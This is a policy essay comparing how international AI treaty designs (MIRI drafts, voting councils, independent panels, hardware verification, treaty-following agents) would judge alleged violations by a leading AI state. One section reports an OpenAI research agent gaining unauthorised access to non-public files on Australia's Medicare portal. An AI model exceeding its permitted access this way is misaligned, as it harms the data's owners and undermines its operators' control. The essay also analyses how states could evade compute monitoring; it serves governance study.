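The MIRI drafts require "credible evidence" before a member launches an attack as a Protective Action, but they set no standard of evidence for the council's verdict. The council only has to "determine" that there was a violation, and it doesn't have to publish its reasons, although a state that attacks must publish its own. The accused can answer the complaint in writing, but has no stated right to see the evidence or question the inspectors.

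Article XI provides no appeal to a court. In the book's treaty, the conference of all members considers cases that the council reports to it, but the text does not make clear whether the conference can overturn a verdict. The notes to both drafts mention that the Chemical Weapons Convention encourages members to take disputes to the International Court of Justice, but neither draft makes this a rule.

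Some of the obligations are also much more open to argument than a count of operations. The two-power draft restricts research into training methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", according to MIRI. Honest experts could disagree about whether a new method did that, and a government could easily find an expert to support its ally. In an emergency, the head of the secretariat can also change the numerical limits immediately, for up to 30 days before the council has to approve the change. An official under pressure from one power could use this to outlaw a rival's project that was already under way.

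MIRI suggests that governments adopt its agreement in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips at home. In the second stage, they would set up secure channels between senior officials, tell each other about major training runs in advance, and test verification methods together. The incident channel announced in September 2026 resembles one part of this stage. Rules for judging violations would come only later, with binding limits. By then, both governments would have their own inspectors and evidence, and probably a fair idea of which was more likely to be accused.

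## How four designs would handle a complaint against a leading AI state

### Few suppliers, secret evidence and little time

A few companies supply the hardware for advanced AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, notes that only ASML, a Dutch firm, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of those chips, and two South Korean firms and one American firm make the fast memory the chips need. Most governments have to buy or rent computing power from abroad, so a leading AI state could reward or punish a council member by changing its export licences. American aid rises when a country joins the Security Council, and access to chips could serve the same purpose on an AI council.

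Both sides in an AI dispute would have secrets to protect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, points out that developers often treat their models' architecture as highly sensitive. Cryptographic proofs might one day show that a training run kept to the rules without revealing anything else, but existing ones do not hide the architecture and, by a rough estimate, increase the computing required by a factor of 500,000. The accuser may be just as reluctant to show evidence that came from a spy.

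A state could also finish breaking the rule before a council met. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that as long as AI chips exist, a country that defied their agreement might succeed quickly. How quickly depends on where governments set the limit. The table assumes that an H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, runs at 40 per cent of its peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The last column shows whether Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites would find a site that nobody had tried to hide.

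| H100 chips at the site | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Time to perform 10²⁷ operations | Would satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years | Probably not |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years | Mostly |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9 to 10 months | Yes |

A state could therefore exceed the MIRI drafts' limit of 10²⁴ in about a month, in a building with the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. A limit of 10²⁷ is easier to enforce, because exceeding it would take a huge site most of a year, but it permits much more powerful models. Koopmanschap and Barten also cannot rule out that a determined state could hide 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, and thinks around a million would remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

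### The Medicare portal

Private companies do most of the work on advanced AI, and their accidents can become a matter between governments. On 18 June 2026, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) that OpenAI's researchers were using to study public medical spending gained unauthorised access to non-public files. The files were on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company did not notify Australia until 10 September, 12 weeks after the event. It wrote to a public mailbox, and the prime minister's office did not hear about the incident for another nine days.

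Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend" and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. At the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) on 24 September, a journalist asked whether a state was behind the incident. The accounts published since describe a company's research task that went wrong, but a government might not believe the same explanation from a rival's laboratory.

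Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then raised the matter at the UN. Australia had just joined more than 20 other countries in calling for control of the most advanced AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). But President Trump used his UN speech to attack calls to slow AI down, according to FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026). The two governments already disagreed about Australia's rules for American technology companies.

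If an agreement had made each member responsible for the AI systems its companies run, Australia could have filed a complaint against the United States. It would have been accusing its most important ally over a breach it learned about only because OpenAI reported it. A council would then have had to decide whether the US government had supervised OpenAI properly, and it could not have settled that by counting computing operations.

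### An invented complaint

In this invented case, State A, a leading AI power, has agreed with other states to train no model with more than 10²⁵ operations. State B, its main rival, accuses it of breaking this limit at a data centre that A has declared as running existing models for customers. B has an informant there, who says that 20,000 chips are two weeks into a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. At the rate assumed in the table, the run will take about six weeks, so about four remain. A denies the accusation, and B does not want to expose its informant.

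**Two members acting by consensus.** If A and B are the only voting members, A can refuse to open an inquiry, keep inspectors out, reject a finding against it and veto any remedy. B can also block each step, including a finding that clears A. Since A can lose only with its own consent, it has no need to plan for losing. The council will never wrongly convict A, but it will also let A escape if it is guilty, unless A confesses.

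With no verdict, B can still cut trade, leave the agreement and restart its own training, or attack the data centre. Routine monitoring may serve B better than a complaint if B's inspectors already have access to the site, as they would under the two-power draft. A smaller state without a seat could complain, but A and the other power would decide the outcome.

**Fifteen members by majority, with the accused voting.** Suppose the council needs eight votes for every decision except opening a case, which any member can do alone. Four members depend on A for chips and always vote with it. Two always vote with B, and the remaining seven judge on the evidence. A cannot stop a case from being opened, but it and its four allies can block the inspection, the verdict or the remedy if at least three of the seven vote with them or abstain.

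Before an inspection, these seven governments have little evidence except B's account of an informant they cannot question. If A is guilty and each government reads this account correctly 60 per cent of the time, the council approves an inspection only 42 per cent of the time. If each then reads the inspectors' report correctly 70 per cent of the time, the council convicts in 65 per cent of the cases it inspects, as in the earlier fifteen-member calculation. The council therefore has about a 27 per cent chance of convicting A if it is guilty, and about a 0.3 per cent chance if it is innocent.

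These rates are only illustrative, and the two votes would not be independent, because a government that doubted B's account might also doubt the inspectors. But requiring a vote before the inspection clearly favours the accused. If A loses anyway, it can refuse to carry out the remedy, threaten to restrict chip supplies to states that voted against it, or leave the agreement.

**The same council without the parties.** Now neither A nor B may vote, and an inspection goes ahead unless 12 of the fifteen members (three-quarters) vote to stop it. To block it, A would need the votes of 12 of the other 13 governments, so B's two friends are enough to secure the inspection. B could abuse this by requesting inspections just to slow A's work or study its technology, so the more likely error at this step is a pointless inspection.

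Seven votes now make a majority, and A's four friends again need three others to block a verdict or a remedy. Excluding A and B takes one vote from each side, so the council still convicts a guilty A 65 per cent of the time and an innocent A 3 per cent of the time, as it would if they had voted. The inspection rule, not the exclusion of the parties, raises the overall chance of catching a guilty A from 27 to 65 per cent. If the treaty still required eight votes, a majority of all fifteen members, as the Chicago Convention does for the ICAO Council, that chance would fall to 33 per cent.

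A can still keep the inspectors out by disputing their credentials or their route through the building, and it only has to do so for four weeks. The treaty would need to treat a refusal as a violation in itself, and somebody would have to decide whether A's safety or security objections were genuine, as the IAEA Board has had to do with Iran. If A loses the vote, it can still ignore the remedy, leave, or campaign to replace the governments that voted against it.

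**An independent panel.** In the last design, seven experts decide whether to open an inquiry, send inspectors, declare a violation and impose a remedy. Under reverse consensus, the rule used for WTO rulings, each decision stands unless the member states agree by consensus to reject it, so no government can block a step alone.

Suppose the panel agrees to hear B's complaint, and its members judge no better than the seven open-minded governments on the council. If A is guilty, a majority approves an inspection 71 per cent of the time and convicts in 87 per cent of the cases inspected, so the chance of convicting A is about 62 per cent. The chance of convicting an innocent A is about 4 per cent. If the experts' knowledge of AI makes each of them right about the inspectors' report 80 per cent of the time, the chance of convicting a guilty A rises to 69 per cent and the chance of convicting an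 innocent A falls to 1 per cent.

The panel therefore catches a guilty A far more often than the council on which A votes, but about as often as the council with inspection by default. If the panel's inspections also went ahead by default, it would convict a guilty A 87 per cent of the time. It would also convict an innocent A 13 per cent of the time, and these mistakes would be hard to correct because the panel's findings are hard to block.

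A panel would also need fair appointments, since judges on international courts tend to favour states like their own. If A loses, it can ignore the finding, withhold its contributions, or block the next appointments, as the United States did to the WTO's appeal judges. A rule that lets someone else fill empty seats would deal with blocked appointments, but it would not get inspectors into A's data centre.

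| | Two members, consensus | Fifteen members, majority | Parties excluded, inspection by default | Independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the inquiry | A or B | Nobody | Nobody | The panel, or all members together |
| Who can stop the inspection | A or B | Eight members who do not vote for it | 12 members who vote against it | The panel, or all members together |
| Who can stop a verdict or remedy | A or B | Eight members who do not vote for it | Seven voters who do not vote for it | The panel, or all members together |
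| Chance of convicting a guilty A | None unless A agrees | 27% | 65% | 62% |
| Chance of convicting an innocent A | None | 0.3% | 3% | 4% |
| What A can do if it loses | It cannot lose without agreeing | Ignore the remedy, punish voters, leave | Ignore the remedy, campaign for new members, leave | Ignore the finding, block appointments, leave |

The table shows who can stop a step by voting. In all four designs, A can also lock its doors.

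None of these designs would necessarily stop the run in time. ICAO's aviation council took more than three years to rule on Flight MH17. After four weeks, A would have a finished model that it could copy to other sites. An order to delete every copy would be almost impossible to verify. A rule that halted all computing at a disputed site until inspectors arrived might therefore achieve more than a verdict, but it would also disrupt A's customers each time B made a false accusation.

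### Whether an AI agreement needs impartial judges

Smaller states have good reason to ask for a fair judge before they accept limits that the largest powers might break. China formally proposed an international AI organisation in July 2025. Jianyun Huang's *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) proposes a world AI organisation with binding standards, monitoring and a dispute procedure. States would have equal standing in its full assembly, which Huang thinks would give poorer countries some leverage over technologically advanced ones. Huang admits that members with different interests often deadlock, and suggests starting with a general treaty and adding stricter obligations as governments agree to them.

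Equal votes alone would not make the verdicts impartial, as the Human Rights Council's record shows. An AI agreement also probably doesn't need the consent of most states to work, because most of them could not build a forbidden model. Scher and colleagues expect an American-Chinese coalition to bring in nearly all other states through its influence, offers of security and access to AI, and sanctions if necessary. Many governments have already accepted unequal terms in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

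This objection is much weaker for the places that make the hardware. The two powers could not track every new chip without the cooperation of the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, none of which would have a vote in a council of two. A country such as Australia also has an interest in who judges a complaint, because another country's AI could harm it.

Scher and colleagues rely more on each power being able to verify the other's compliance "to their satisfaction" and to respond if it finds cheating. Arms control offers some support for this. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts developed a detector that told the missiles apart by their neutron radiation. According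 to the paper, there is no comparable test for whether an AI system will cause harm.

Mutual verification works less well when the two sides read the same evidence differently. In the invented case, B believes its informant and prepares to retaliate. If the informant is wrong, A sees an unprovoked attack on a data centre that was only serving customers. Other governments must then decide whom to support without an inquiry that both sides accept, and many will probably side with whoever supplies their chips. An impartial verdict could not force A to stop, but it would help other governments decide whether to join sanctions.

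B's ability to respond may also be a poor deterrent. The prospect of a rival restarting training afterwards will not deter a state that expects a decisive advantage from finishing first. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine what response would deter a violation, or how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, so the technical case for mutual verification is still incomplete.

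### Who checks the measuring tools

If instruments could reliably count computing operations, there might be little left to judge. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, uses limits on computing as a proxy for safety because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to base an agreement on it directly.

States still have to trust whoever makes the instruments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a scheme in which a chip produces signed reports about its own software, using keys the manufacturer fused into it. If the manufacturer is Nvidia, China has to trust an American company. The paper also notes that an attacker may be able to learn what the chip protects by analysing its timing or power use.

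Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that avoids the need for a shared trusted chip. They cite a survey which found that no single method gives enough assurance that a capable adversary has not tampered with a processor. Their design would work as follows:

1. Devices on every cable between the data centre and the outside world compute a hash, a short code that acts as a fingerprint, for all the data that passes through.
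2. The inspecting state receives only the hashes, which do not reveal the data. The operator keeps the data.
3. Simple optical splitters give each side a copy of the signals, so that it can check the other's equipment with its own.
4. The inspectors later pick hashes at random. The operator has to produce the matching data in a secure facility, which checks them against the work it declared without showing them to the inspectors.

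If inspectors check k records and a share p of all records is false, their chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 3,200 checks, they have a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who falsifies one record in a thousand. If the operator falsifies one in ten thousand, the chance is 27 per cent.

The device would make it difficult for A to move a forbidden model out of its data centre over the cables without leaving evidence, but it would not prevent A from training one there. The design depends on separate physical monitoring to stop A from adding a hidden connection, and it cannot find data centres that A has not declared. The device is still only a design, though Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

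Even good instruments would leave several decisions to people. AI computations do not always give the same result when repeated, so somebody has to decide how large a mismatch counts as cheating. State A might combine the results of two training jobs that each stay below the limit and claim that the treaty counts them separately. It might also refuse to hand over a record because of a military secret.

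The limit would keep changing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. To keep the same standard, governments would have to cut the limit to a ninth of its original level within two years, and a state whose next project fell between the old and new limits would have an obvious reason to object. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals with strict limits, and the highest limit is a thousand times the lowest. Measurement can make a verdict on one training run more objective, but governments would still have to choose the limit.

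### AI systems that follow treaties

Another way to avoid verdicts is to prevent violations. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states deploy AI agents that follow their instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty. If A's agents managed its data centres, for example, they would refuse to start the forbidden run. With the commitment built into the agents, states might not have to monitor each government's use of them as intrusively. The proposal could also cover rules that can't be checked by counting operations, such as a ban on cyberattacks against another country's infrastructure.

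B would still need to know that A's agents had been built this way, and that A had no others. Human engineers could also start the run themselves. Inspectors would face the same problems of hidden sites and trusted hardware as before, and would also have to test how an agent would behave in situations that have not arisen yet.

The agents would also have to interpret the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* considers having them apply the general rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or writing special rules with an arbitration body to settle disagreements. Suppose A's agents concluded that two linked training jobs were legal, and B's agents concluded that they were illegal. The two governments would have to agree, or arbitrators would have to decide, in which case the states would again have to choose their judges.

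*Treaty-Following AI* also argues that states should be legally responsible for what their agents do. That would make it harder for a government to blame a violation on its software. But the proposal focuses on agents that states deploy and leaves out those of private companies, so it would not have covered the OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal.
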